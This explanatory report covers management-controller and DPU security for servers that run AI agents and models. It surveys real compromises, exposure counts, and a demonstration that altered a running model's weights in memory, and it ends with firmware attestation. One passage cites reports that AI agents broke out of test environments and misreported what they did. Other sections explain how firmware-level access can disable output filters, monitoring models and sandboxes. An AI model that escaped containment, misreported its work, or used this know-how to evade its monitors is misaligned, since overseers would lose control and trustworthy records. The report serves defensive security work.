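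The reports disagree about how far apart the two discoveries were. Faisal puts them at around the same time and relays Anthropic's warning that if two laboratories found the flaw within weeks of each other, others with similar tools could have found it too. The Hacker News, which draws on Google's own technical analysis, dates Google's discovery to May, about four months before Anthropic's. The later dates are consistent, and the May date seems more reliable because it comes from the company that made the discovery. The warning still applies if the gap was longer, because the flaw then stayed open for longer after the first AI system had found it, and anyone else with a capable model could have been looking during that time.

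An authorised agent could increase the exposure without doing anything wrong. Faisal reports that a machine is vulnerable for seconds to a few minutes each time it starts over the network, and only to an attacker on the local network. A maintenance agent that reinstalls 500 unpatched servers this way overnight creates 500 such periods. A company can avoid this by having the agent check the boot firmware version before each reinstallation and leave unpatched machines for an engineer.

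Finding a flaw so that it can be fixed does not show a tendency to misuse flaws. Google and Anthropic used their models to examine the code for security research, and the results went to the people who could fix it. In Google's case, the security team built the working demonstration after the review system had found the flaw, so the discovery does not show that the system could have carried out an attack alone. An unauthorised agent would also have to get onto the right network, find a machine at the right moment and know which firmware it ran. Still, a lack of expertise is now less of a barrier, because an intruder who could not have found such a flaw alone might find one with a model's help.

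The EDK II discovery also does not show whether an agent has ever acted through a management controller without permission. Such a case would be hard to recognise. The company would first have to notice the intrusion, then show that a model, rather than a person or an ordinary script, had chosen the steps. The username and time in the controller's log would not show which of these it was. Rapid requests might suggest automation, but administrators' scripts are fast too. The best proof would be the agent's transcript, which the company would not have if an intruder ran the agent. A lack of public cases would therefore be only weak evidence that none had occurred.

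## What happened when management controllers were compromised?

Only a few break-ins to management controllers are public, and as far as the record shows, people carried them out. These cases are still the best guide to what an AI agent could do with the same access and how a server's owner might detect it. Laboratory demonstrations, in which researchers attack controllers they own or rent, are more common, and surveys have counted tens of thousands of controllers that anyone on the internet can reach. This work shows that attacks are possible and how many machines they could affect, but it is not evidence of actual break-ins.

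### The warnings of 2013

Many of the administrators who replied to Schneier's post about Dan Farmer's warning thought the problem was old and that putting controllers on a separate network was enough to manage it. Farmer answered that an intruder who takes over a server can reach its controller from inside the machine, and from there reach other controllers that share its password. A company should therefore distrust the controller of any server that an intruder has entered, even after cleaning the server's disk. Farmer also asked whether people who retired a server shredded its controller.

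Bonkoski and Halderman, at the University of Michigan, tested the warning the same year. In *Illuminating the Security Issues with Lights-Out Server Management*, they called Farmer's criticisms largely conjecture, then analyzed the controller firmware of one Supermicro server. They found basic programming errors that gave them full control of the controller, which would let an intruder take over the host. In a quick check of the 64 firmware files on offer from Supermicro for download, 30 appeared to have the same kinds of errors. They concluded that Farmer had been right. Supermicro told them that it was working on a fix.

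On 7 May 2013, researchers scanned every public internet address and found more than 100,000 management controllers. They recognised the devices by the security certificates that Supermicro, Dell and HP installed at the factory, so they would have missed any controller whose owner had replaced the certificate. In *Lights Out*, a conference talk looking back on this research, Moore (2026) says roughly 40 per cent of the controllers were vulnerable.

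In 2013, the flaws and the number of exposed machines were well documented, but Bonkoski and Halderman had much less evidence of attacks, and the harm was mostly a prediction. Anecdotes suggested that spammers were using some controllers to send mail, but the two researchers considered it unclear whether attackers were exploiting the flaws. They proposed setting up a decoy controller to find out.

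### A change that survived a server's return

Some later attackers demanded ransoms, so their victims could notice the attacks without special tools. iTnews' *HPE servers targeted by ransomware criminals* describes criminals who encrypted files on HPE servers with exposed management interfaces and demanded two bitcoin for a decryption tool. An Iranian researcher published a screenshot of one of the ransom notices. Moore's timeline dates this kind of attack to 2017 and 2018, when attackers exploited a flaw in HPE's iLO 4 controllers and a type of ransomware called JungleSec appeared.

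In 2019, researchers at the firmware security company Eclypsium came close to testing Farmer's question about retired servers, in work they called Cloudborne. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro Servers Can Be Easily Backdoored After All*, they rented a physical server from IBM's cloud, installed a backdoor in its management controller and gave the server back. IBM put it back up for rent. The researchers later rented the same server again and found their backdoor still active.

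Cloudborne was a demonstration rather than a real intrusion, but it took place on a commercial service. The researchers noticed the surviving change because they had made it and knew where to look. The next customer to rent the server would have had no reason to examine the controller, and a freshly installed operating system would have looked clean.

Tom's Hardware concludes that IBM lacked a proper process for cleaning returned servers. One machine is weak evidence about a whole company's process, but it does show that a provider can prepare a server for its next customer without removing what the previous customer left in the controller. It is unknown whether any criminal had used the method before the researchers did. A search at the time would have had to include the controllers of servers already assigned to other customers.

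Moore notes that bare-metal providers disable the internal channel that lets a host administer its own controller, and lists this as evidence of exploitation. But a company may take this precaution without having found an attack, so it is better evidence that providers take the risk seriously.

Eclypsium's researchers recommended that providers include firmware when they clean returned servers, and that they monitor it for changes. According to Tom's Hardware, the process should include updating the controller's firmware. This is sound advice if the controller actually installs the update, but attacks in Iran, first seen in 2020, showed that it may not.

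### iLOBleed and the updates that never happened

On 28 December 2021, Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, published a report on a rootkit that it had found in the firmware of HP's iLO controllers and named iLOBleed. A rootkit is a program that gives an intruder control of a machine while hiding its own presence. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* reports that Amnpardaz had investigated several such incidents since 2020. The intruder had hidden the rootkit in the controller, where it would survive a reinstallation of the operating system.

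The rootkit repeatedly wiped the server's disks. Amnpardaz suggested that the intruder wanted to destroy the data again if an administrator reinstalled the operating system. An administrator who could observe only the host would have seen the server lose its data, work normally after a reinstallation and then lose its data again. They would probably have suspected a failing disk or an intruder in the operating system before the controller.

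Updating the firmware, the usual remedy, would also have seemed to work. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* explains that the rootkit blocked firmware updates, which left the old firmware and the rootkit in place, but displayed them as successful, with the expected messages and log entries. It took the exact version number from the update file and showed it in the controller's web interface.

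The forgery was detectable because the rootkit showed the new version number on iLO web pages with the old design, which HP had changed considerably. Amnpardaz told worried owners that checking the look of the interface was the best way to detect the infection, but warned that the intruders could correct the mistake later. Amnpardaz was working on a tool to verify the firmware itself.

Amnpardaz did not name the victims or say how many there were, and it could not identify the attacker. It also did not know how the rootkit got onto the controllers. The intruder might have exploited old flaws in the iLO firmware over the network or reached the controllers through a host that was already compromised. At least a year passed between some of the incidents and the report, but it is unknown how long the rootkit stayed on each server before anyone found it.

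HPE's notice, which BugZero (2022) reproduces, limits the problem to iLO 4 and links it to a flaw that HPE had fixed in 2017. SecurityWeek reports that even after an owner had installed the fix, an intruder could reinstall an older, vulnerable version on most models, and that only the newest generation had a setting to prevent this, which was off by default. A record of installing the fix in 2017 would therefore not prove that the controller still ran it in 2020.

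Volunteers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure tried to warn other owners. They began scanning the internet for open iLO interfaces on 1 January 2022, sent two rounds of notifications and closed the case on 9 March (Hulshof, *DIVD-2021-00039*). Late that January, Kopriva (2022) reported in *Over 20 thousand servers have their iLO interfaces exposed to the internet* that many of the exposed interfaces ran outdated firmware. Such scans find machines that an intruder could reach, but they are much less effective at finding machines that an intruder has already altered, because the rootkit controls which version the controller reports.

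### What is a controller's report about itself worth?

A report is useful evidence to the extent that it would change if the facts did. With iLOBleed, healthy and compromised controllers both reported a successful update, so the report did not help tell them apart.

Suppose a company has 1,000 controllers, and an intruder has put a similar rootkit on 10 of them. The company updates all 1,000, and every one reports success. Because a controller reports success whether or not it is compromised, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance that any given controller is compromised stays at 1 per cent.

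Now suppose that technicians read the firmware directly from each storage chip, bypassing the controller, and compare it with the maker's original. If this check finds 9 of the 10 altered controllers with no false alarms, 1 compromised controller remains among the 991 that passed. The chance that any one of those is compromised falls to about 0.1 per cent, because the rootkit cannot falsify what the technicians read from the chip.

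A controller's reports about itself can still be evidence that it is compromised. The old web pages revealed iLOBleed even though the rootkit produced them, because a controller with up-to-date firmware would not have shown them. For the same reason, reports of an unexpected version, a missing log or a failed update are worth following up. Reassuring reports deserve less weight, since an intruder who controls the firmware will try to produce them.

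An AI agent's transcript would not help here, because it only copies the controllers' replies. If an agent had updated the 1,000 controllers, its transcript would match their logs even on the 10 compromised machines.

### The Supermicro allegation

Claims about tampered hardware are even harder to settle without examining the hardware. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that someone had added a tiny chip to Supermicro server boards during manufacture and connected it to the management controller. Apple, one of the companies in the story, denied it. The articles contained few technical details, so outside experts had to assess the claim largely from the pictures.

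In *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, University of Cambridge hardware security researcher Theodore Markettos identified the board in Bloomberg's animation. Markettos found that the alleged chip was well placed to interfere with the controller and judged the story plausible overall, but acknowledged that the animation might be only an artist's concept and summed up the evidence as "few facts, and much supposition".

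Readers with hardware experience disagreed about the same pictures. One engineer argued that a chip in that position would need conspicuous extra wiring. Markettos replied that an altered board design would make the wiring unnecessary. Another reader thought the picture showed an ordinary radio component, which an illustrator might have picked as a generic small chip. Several asked why no customer's firewall had recorded strange traffic from the controllers.

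The denials did not settle the matter either. Some readers thought that Apple would deny the story whether or not it was true, especially if the authorities had asked it to keep quiet. Others objected that this reasoning made the allegation impossible to disprove, since believers could treat both silence and denial as evidence for it. One of them pointed out that producing a couple of the altered boards, with an account of where they came from, would be enough to prove the allegation.

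An independent laboratory could compare a suspect board with the maker's design files, X-ray any component not in the design, and read the controller's firmware directly from its chip. One altered board with a well-documented history would be strong evidence for the allegation. Even a hundred clean boards would not disprove it, because the attackers could have chosen other customers.

Tom's Hardware later presented Cloudborne as partial support for Bloomberg's story, while acknowledging that it did not exactly confirm it. The support is slight, because Eclypsium showed that a customer could alter a controller's firmware, which makes controllers a believable target, but found nothing about what had happened in a factory.

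### The first controller flaw on the US list

On 25 June 2025, CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which federal civilian agencies must fix. The flaw is in MegaRAC, the controller firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. It allows an attacker to bypass the controller's login over the network and gain full administrative access. Eclypsium had disclosed the flaw in March, and its *A Historic First* says this was the first controller flaw to be added to the catalogue.

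CISA based the listing on "evidence of active exploitation" but did not publish the evidence. The listing is still good evidence that somebody attacked real controllers, because CISA requires such evidence before it adds a flaw. NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, shows that federal agencies had three weeks, until 16 July, to fix the product or stop using it. Almost nothing else about the attacks is public. Neither the listing nor Eclypsium's article identifies the victims, the attackers or the damage, or explains how anyone noticed the attacks. It is also unclear whether they began before or after Eclypsium's disclosure.

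Eclypsium lists what an attacker could do with the flaw, such as installing malicious software beneath the operating system, restarting servers endlessly and damaging the hardware with excess voltage, but nothing in the listing shows that the attackers did any of these. Separate equipment can still record the attacker's connections, so Eclypsium overstates the problem when it describes network monitoring as "blind" to such attacks.

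Attacks on controllers also predate the first listing, which came more than three years after the report on iLOBleed and about seven years after the ransom demands on HPE servers. Moore calls the flaw that HPE fixed in 2017 the most exploited iLO flaw, but if Eclypsium's history is right, the catalogue did not list it when the AMI flaw was added. Counting catalogue entries would therefore understate how often attackers have used controllers.

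### What researchers can do in a laboratory

NVIDIA's security researchers had already examined AMI's controller firmware in work that Moore's timeline dates to 2023. Working from a copy of a device's firmware, without the source code, they found 18 flaws and built nine working exploits. NVIDIA reports that the team could get from the controller into the host's operating system without a password for the host. It also confirmed in tests that someone who had taken over the controller could turn off Secure Boot, the risk the NSA warned about. AMI received the technical details and fixed the flaws with its customers.

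The largest recent study comes from runZero, which makes software for finding devices on networks. Its founder, HD Moore, presented the results in 2026. The team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 makers, confirmed 123 findings, and rated 23 of them critical or high. *Lights Out BMC Research* lists OpenBMC and products from Supermicro, HPE, Dell and AMI among those affected. runZero is withholding the technical details until the makers have had time to respond.

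Language models helped with the work, as they did with the discovery of the EDK II flaw. Moore's team used 38 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, in one month. The team gave eight models the same piece of iLO firmware code and checked their answers against twelve entries. All eight found half of the entries, but only one model found another. Most of the project's leads turned out to be wrong, and people still had to sort them and rate their severity. The team tested some findings on nine physical servers from two makers and relied on emulation or code analysis for many of the rest, so some of the 123 findings are better supported than others.

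Most of these flaws require a valid login, which an authorised agent has. A company that gives its agent a read-only account relies on the controller to block everything else, but Moore's findings include ways for an account with few rights to become an administrator. A limited account is still the right choice because it stops mistakes and makes misuse harder, but it offers weaker protection on a controller with unpatched firmware.

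None of this work shows that an intruder has used the flaws, nor is there such evidence for the flaws that other researchers reported in 2025 in how Supermicro controllers check new firmware. Several teams with no inside knowledge have since gained a similar level of control in the laboratory, which shows that whoever wrote the rootkit needed no unique talent.

### How many controllers can an intruder reach?

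In July 2026 the security company Lava reported that it had used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to find 36,872 management controllers that responded on the public internet. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that 24,650 of them returned data derived from an account's password without requiring a login. An attacker can use another computer to work out the password from this data. The weakness is part of IPMI 2.0, and Farmer and others described it in 2013.

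Lava judged that about a third of the passwords were weak or predictable enough to recover. Strong factory passwords were not much safer, even though each server had its own. *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Lava's times for recovering them with modern graphics processors were under a minute for HPE and about an hour for Supermicro. Lava confirmed the Supermicro result on two machines at a US company that rents out servers for AI work and permits such tests. Lava reported the problem the same day, and the company closed the exposure.

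The guessing happens away from the controller, so its logs show no series of failed attempts. They show only a login with the correct password, which looks like one by an administrator or an authorised agent.

Moore's survey was broader. It started with 170,869 addresses gathered through Shodan, of which 126,151 answered. The team then filtered out 27,796 apparent decoys, more than a fifth of the machines that answered. Researchers and defenders set up decoys to attract and study attackers. Counting them as real servers exaggerates the danger, and Help Net Security mentions no similar filter in its account of Lava's count. Moore also examined inventories of corporate networks, where an intruder could reach the controllers only after getting inside.

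| Survey | Method | Controllers counted | Gave out password data before login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonkoski and Halderman, May 2013 | Scan of all public addresses, matching factory certificates from three makers | Over 100,000 | Not measured in the scan |
| Lava, in Help Net Security, July 2026 | Shodan search, public internet | 36,872 | 24,650 |
| Moore, 2026, public | Shodan search, then a new scan with decoys filtered out | 83,659 | 24,129 |
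| Moore, 2026, internal | Inventories of corporate networks | 130,430 | 61,817 |

The fall from over 100,000 to about 84,000 does not show that exposure has declined, because Moore looked for products from many more makers and recognised them in more ways. Lava's smaller total is consistent with Moore's, which includes controllers that showed only a web page. Only 40,634 of the machines in Moore's scan answered IPMI requests, which is close to Lava's count.

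The two 2026 surveys agree most closely on the password weakness, which each found on a little over 24,000 machines. Both used Shodan, so they could have missed the same machines, but their agreement makes the figure more believable than the 75,000 in TechSpot's report on Moore's talk. TechSpot's totals for all controllers, more than 86,000 public and 126,761 internal, differ only slightly from those in Moore's slides, which also vary a little among themselves.

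Lava found some signs of intruders, although exposure alone does not show that a controller was compromised. Help Net Security describes one iLO 4 login page where someone had posted a ransom note demanding 0.3 bitcoin. The intruder had evidently gained enough access to edit the page, but it is unconfirmed whether they had encrypted any files. SANS, a security training organisation, relays a more serious case. Lava's technology chief told the news site Dark Reading that Lava had evidence of a ransomware attack on a large car parts maker that began with exposed controllers. Lava did not name the victim, so outsiders cannot check the account.

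### Which attacks never reach the record?

Most of the known attackers were easy to notice. Some demanded money, and the users of iLOBleed wiped disks repeatedly. Amnpardaz thought it a blatant mistake to use such costly software for destruction, since that made discovery more likely. An intruder who used the same rootkit only to copy data might have stayed hidden much longer, and might never have appeared in a public report.

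If victims trace noisy attacks to the controller more often than quiet ones, the record of known attacks can be badly skewed. Suppose, for illustration, that they trace 90 per cent of noisy attacks but only 1 per cent of quiet ones. If there were 100 noisy attacks and 1,000 quiet ones, the record would contain 90 noisy cases and 10 quiet ones. Nine in ten recorded attacks would be noisy, even though ten in eleven of all attacks were quiet. If there had been no quiet attacks, the record would contain the same 90 noisy cases and look similar. A short list of known attacks is therefore compatible with many hidden ones and also with none.

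Surveys have a related problem, which Moore calls survivor bias. Owners may have fixed or disconnected the weakest public controllers, and attackers may have disabled others, so a scan finds only those that remain. Moore's figures support this, although the decoys obscure it. Before the new findings, an attacker could get into 2,481 public devices and 10,776 internal ones without a password. Without the decoys, that is about 2.5 per cent of public devices and 8.3 per cent of internal ones.

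With the new findings included, the share is about 29 per cent in both groups. This is what one would expect if years of attacks and repairs had removed the public machines with well-known flaws. Nobody yet had a reason to remove machines for flaws that were still secret. Moore's internal sample comes from particular companies and may not be typical, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a low rate of old flaws on the internet is a poor guide to conditions inside a corporate network, where an authorised maintenance agent would normally work.

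Eclypsium, runZero and Lava have a commercial reason to publish flaws and counts of exposed controllers, while a company that finds an intruder in its controllers has reasons to keep quiet. The public record therefore contains far more about possible attacks than about actual compromises.

None of these accounts attributes an attack to an AI agent. The earliest attacks predate agents capable of them, and the attackers' tools in the later cases are unknown. An agent might also behave differently from these intruders, who left ransom notes and wiped disks for their own purposes. An agent that was only trying to finish a maintenance task would have no reason to do either.

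## Can AI monitoring be trusted if the hardware beneath it is compromised?

A company that lets an AI agent maintain its servers will probably monitor the agent with other software. It may log the agent's tool calls, filter the model's output and have a second model read the transcripts. This software also depends on servers, and someone who controls their lower layers may be able to change the monitoring software, the records it reads or the model itself. The monitoring is therefore only as trustworthy as the servers it runs on. In October 2026, researchers demonstrated such an attack by changing a running model's answers from beneath the host's operating system.

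### One request and the machines behind it

Suppose the company in the reinstallation example adds such monitoring. An engineer asks the maintenance agent why a server is slow. The agent's program runs on the management machine and sends the question to a model server, which holds the model's weights (its learned parameters) in memory. When the model server loaded the weights, it compared the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, with the one the model's developer published.

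The model writes a reply that contains a tool call. An output filter on the model server checks the reply for forbidden actions and passes it to the agent's program, which logs the tool call and carries it out. A few seconds later, a second model on a monitoring server reads the transcript and alerts an engineer if something looks wrong.

Each machine has its own chain of trust, in which every layer depends on the ones below it. On the model server, the filter depends on the kernel, the boot firmware and any component that can change memory or firmware from outside the host's processor. Eclypsium describes what controls a running model as a "hierarchy of software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors, and I/O devices" (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*).

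| Monitor | What it checks | Where it runs | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the model file | The file's hash at loading | Model server | The weights in memory do not change after loading |
| Output filter | Each reply from the model | Model server | Nobody has changed the filter's code or rules |
| Tool-call log | Each tool call and its result | Management machine | The machine keeps what the agent's program wrote, and the results are true |
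| Monitoring model | The transcript | Monitoring server | The transcript arrives complete, and the monitoring model's own weights are intact |

The evidence that remains depends on what an intruder alters. If the intruder alters the agent's weights, the filter, log and monitoring model can all keep working correctly, so the transcript will accurately record what the altered model wrote. A reviewer may notice if the output looks wrong. If the intruder alters the filter or the monitoring model, harmful actions may raise no alert, but a person reading the transcript later could still find them. If the intruder alters the transcript, investigators have to rely on the other records from the reinstallation example.

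Several monitors give less protection when they run on the same server, because an intruder who controls its firmware can disable them all. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions, and their misses are unrelated. Together they miss 1 per cent. If both run on one server, and there is a 1 per cent chance that an intruder controls its firmware and has disabled them, the expected share missed rises to about 2 per cent. A third such monitor on that server would reduce it to about 1.1 per cent, but no number of additional monitors could bring it below 1 per cent.

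Moving one of the two original monitors to another server with the same level of risk would reduce the share to about 1.2 per cent without adding a monitor. That figure holds only if the risks to the two servers are independent, which they are not if the controllers share a password or the same agent maintains both.

The maintenance agent could also reinstall the monitoring server by mistake, as it could the log server. The alerts would then stop, and engineers might assume nothing was wrong. The company can reduce this risk by having the agent's program block tool calls whenever the monitoring model stops responding.

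### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium, the company that disclosed Cloudborne, published research in which it altered a running AI model. The demonstration used an NVIDIA computing platform, and Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) names NVIDIA as its partner in the work.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how researchers remotely altered a model's weights and raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. An altered model also advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate medical care. Eclypsium said that such an attack could take less than a minute and that users would notice nothing. That estimate probably covers only the change itself, because an attacker would first need access to the right component.

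That component could be either the management controller or a DPU (a programmable network card), according to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish summary of CNN's story about the research. The attacker needs access to one of them, and certain protections have to be off. An attacker with access to the DPU can then read and change code and data in the machine's memory.

The demonstration is therefore best read as evidence about the DPU. An attack might also start from the controller, but Kalaycı does not report that the researchers used it. Eclypsium had separately warned that a backdoor in the controller of an NVIDIA DGX server could let an attacker control the models on it, their training data and their results. The demonstration makes that warning more plausible because it shows that a component outside the host's processor can alter a running model, but it does not show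 that the controller can do the same.

Checking the model file would not reveal such a change, because the file on disk can stay the same while the copy in memory changes. Eclypsium calls this difference an "integrity gap" in a report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). The gap also affects system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model) and adapters (small sets of additional weights that adjust its behaviour). Signed reports of what a server has loaded can also miss later changes, since NVIDIA describes the check that precedes confidential work on its hardware as "typically a one-time startup event".

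An administrator who restarts a model server because the model gives strange answers will normally reload the weights from the file. If the file is intact, the restart repairs the model but destroys the altered copy in memory, which investigators may need as evidence. A company that suspects tampering should therefore save the contents of memory before restarting, preferably by a method that does not depend on the suspect component.

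A doctor who read the altered advice about chest pain would probably recognise the danger, and a filter for medical advice might flag it too. The altered forecast would be harder to detect because nobody knows the correct probability, and Kalaycı describes the increase as significant without giving a figure. An analyst who asked the model only once would have no other answer to compare it with.

Crude tampering is easier to notice than subtle tampering. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes University of Toronto research in which changing a single bit in a graphics processor's memory reduced a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Almost any routine test would detect such a large drop, but the same test could miss a change that affects only a few subjects. If the change affected one question in 10,000, a test of 100 random questions would have only about a 1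 per cent chance of including an affected one.

A company would be more likely to detect tampering if it tested the model on subjects where errors would do the most harm and compared the answers with those of a model on a separately managed server. For a maintenance agent, the tests would include requests to restart machines and change security settings. Models that write code need similar tests. Geller quotes a warning in Eclypsium's report that a subtle change could bias a model towards weaker certificate checks or unsafe software components. An engineer might assume the resulting code was an ordinary model error.

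The result is credible, although Eclypsium sells security monitoring for AI data centres and so has an interest in it. Eclypsium (2025) also announced that it had joined NVIDIA's start-up programme, so the partners already had a relationship. But NVIDIA had little to gain from exaggerating a weakness in its own platform. Kalaycı also reports that two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and found them credible and worth taking seriously.

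However, people carried out this attack, and on a machine where the necessary conditions were in place. No AI agent decided to alter a model, found a way to the DPU or disabled a protection on its own initiative. The research is evidence about what an agent with such access might be able to do, but not about whether it would try. The DPU is also not always an intruder's best target. Geller describes the host, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target, though endpoint tools are more likely to notice an intruder there.

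### Do memory protections block the attack?

NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block this route, as 何 reports. Eclypsium says that how well security controls work depends on how companies configure and use them, according to Kalaycı.

Both companies can be right. The attack needed the protections to be off, so its success does not contradict NVIDIA's claim that they work. But they don't help a company that has not turned them on. The disagreement is about how many servers run with the protections off, and one demonstration on one configuration cannot settle that. A survey of the settings on working AI servers would be much better evidence. Eclypsium also thinks the problem extends beyond NVIDIA's hardware. That is plausible because other makers' devices can access memory too, but the demonstration was on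 NVIDIA's platform.

NVIDIA's reply probably refers at least partly to the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a part of many processors that limits which areas of memory an attached device can read or change. The IOMMU protects a server only if the firmware and operating system have enabled and configured it correctly. A company can check this on each model server, and again after firmware updates. It should also deny its maintenance agent permission to change boot firmware settings on the servers that run the agent's own model and monitors.

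Some processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory, which adds further protection, but this feature has had flaws as well. In November 2026 The Hacker News described two attacks on AMD's version. One could change a virtual machine's memory and fake the signed report of the software it runs. Both require control of the hypervisor, so they mainly endanger customers who do not trust their cloud provider or whose provider has been breached.

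### NVIDIA's agent safety platform

NVIDIA also pointed to a new security platform, which 何 says would defend against hardware attacks and keep AI agents under control. The description fits the Open Agent Safety Platform, which NVIDIA announced on 28 September, a month before Eclypsium published its research. ABC News' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026) gives the same date and a similar purpose.

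The platform is mainly a response to misbehaving agents. In its announcement, NVIDIA (2026) cites reports from several AI laboratories that agents had broken out of their test environments and that some had misreported what they did. NVIDIA concludes that agents need security controls independent of the agents, and its design combines two.

OpenShell is software that runs on the host's processor and confines the agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment. It denies access unless the company has granted it for the task. NVIDIA says that OpenShell enforces these rules outside the agent's process, where the model's output cannot influence them. This helps against an agent that tries to get past a rule by persuasion or by writing code. But OpenShell still depends on the host's kernel and firmware. A compromised kernel or compromised firmware could change OpenShell's code or rules in memory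 and remove the restriction without any action by the agent's process.

The other control, Sentry, runs on a BlueField-4 DPU, which sits on the only network path between the agent and the model. Sentry decrypts the agent's traffic and compares its requests with the company's rules (NVIDIA, 2026). Specialised AI models look for changes in the agent's behaviour, while another component inspects the memory of the environment in which the agent runs. Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds, according to NVIDIA, and keeps tamper-evident records for investigators.

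NVIDIA describes Sentry as "trusted even when host resources can't be trusted". Sentry runs on a separate card, a DPU, so it can still record and block an agent's requests if an intruder or the agent has taken over the host's operating system. But moving the monitor to a DPU makes the DPU's security more important, because the company using Sentry then has to trust the card. Kalaycı names a DPU as one of the two starting points for Eclypsium's attack. Neither Kalaycı nor 何 reports that Sentry was running during the demonstration, so it does not show that Eclypsium defeated Sentry.

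Sentry might also miss altered weights even if the card is sound. It inspects the memory of the agent's environment, but the weights may be in a graphics processor on another server. An altered model could give bad advice through a permitted connection without breaking any access rule. Sentry's behavioural models might detect advice that differed enough from the model's usual output, but a small shift in a forecast would be hard to detect.

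The card has to read the memory it inspects, so a company cannot block all access from the card. Before relying on such a monitor, the company should find out whether the card can also change that memory and who can replace the card's firmware. If the maintenance agent can replace the firmware, it can alter its own monitor.

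## Can a server prove which firmware it is running?

A company can't rely on a management controller or DPU to report its own firmware accurately, because compromised firmware can send a false report, as iLOBleed did when it reported updates that had never happened. A protected component can provide more reliable evidence by measuring the firmware before that firmware starts and sending a signed report to another computer. The report can show which code the server loaded, but not how anyone later used that code.

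### Signed firmware, measured boot and attestation

Server makers sign their firmware with a private key. Before a component installs or starts a new version, it checks the signature with the matching public key and refuses the version if the check fails. A valid signature shows that the maker approved this exact firmware at some point, but the firmware may still be outdated or flawed, because the signature on an old version stays valid after someone finds a flaw in it. Some components therefore also have rollback protection, which makes them refuse versions older than a set minimum.

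During measured boot, each piece of firmware calculates a hash of the next piece, stores the hash as a measurement, and then hands over control. A machine with altered firmware still starts normally, because measured boot does not block anything, but its stored measurements differ from those of an unaltered machine.

Attestation lets a computer outside the machine check the measurements. A protected component signs them with a key that the rest of the machine cannot read, and the outside computer checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected ones. Without the signature, compromised software on the machine could replace the measurements with false ones.

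An intruder could replace a controller's current firmware with an old version that has a known flaw. Without rollback protection, the old version passes the signature check because the maker signed it. Measured boot records the old version's hash but doesn't report it outside the machine. Attestation does, so the company can detect the change by comparing that hash with the current version's. The signature check is more useful against firmware the maker never signed, because it stops that firmware from starting, whereas attestation only reports it afterwards.

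### The steps of attestation

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define a common set of roles for attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published the document as RFC 9334. It is informational and prescribes no particular protocol, so different makers' systems can fit the same roles. In the example of the company with a maintenance agent, they might look like this:

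| Role | Task | In the company |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | A server, or one component such as its controller |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The maker of the chip that signs |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved firmware should produce | The maker of the firmware |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A separate machine that the agent cannot administer |
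| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The system that gives out controller passwords |

Measurement starts at the root of trust, often a small program in read-only memory that nobody can change after manufacture. No earlier component measures the root, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer. The root measures the first piece of replaceable firmware, which measures the next, and so on. Each piece runs only after the previous one has measured it, so altered firmware cannot prevent its own measurement. The altered firmware must also be unable to change the stored result later.

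Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM depends on another component to collect its measurements. If that component supplies a false value, the TPM stores and signs it, and the signature is still valid.

To request a report, the verifier sends the attester a nonce, a random number it has not used before. The attester's protected component signs the nonce together with the measurements. The verifier then checks that the signature comes from a key the maker has certified, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that the measurements match the reference values.

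The verifier passes its result to the relying party, which decides for itself how to respond. In RFC 9334, the relying party does not trust an attester until it has an acceptable result. If a server fails, the relying party might limit its access, take it out of service or flag it for repair. In the company's case, the password system could withhold controller passwords from the agent's management machine until that machine passed. *Why Hardware-Attested Credentials for AI Infrastructure* recommends a similar arrangement, in which a server receives login credentials only after its hardware passes the check.

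The relying party also has to trust the verifier, and can ask it for its own attestation report. RFC 9334 allows one party to hold several roles, but the company should keep them separate. If the maintenance agent could both install firmware and edit the reference values, it could approve its own changes.

### An example with three pieces of firmware

The protected component usually keeps the measurements in a register, a small storage location that other software cannot write to directly. Software can only add a measurement by this rule:

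new value = H(old value || measurement)

The two bars mean that the component joins the old value and the measurement end to end. H is a hash function, which turns the joined values into a new value of fixed length. The register returns to its starting value only when the component restarts.

A toy version uses two-digit numbers. H is the remainder after joining the two numbers into one four-digit number and dividing by 97. Suppose a controller starts a boot loader with measurement 12, an operating system with measurement 45 and management software with measurement 30. An intruder then changes the operating system. Its measurement is now 71, because even a small change to a file gives an unrelated hash.

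| Step | Approved firmware | Changed operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 00 | 00 |
| Add the boot loader | 0012 gives 12 | 0012 gives 12 |
| Add the operating system | 1245 gives 81 | 1271 gives 10 |
| Add the management software | 8130 gives 79 | 1030 gives 60 |

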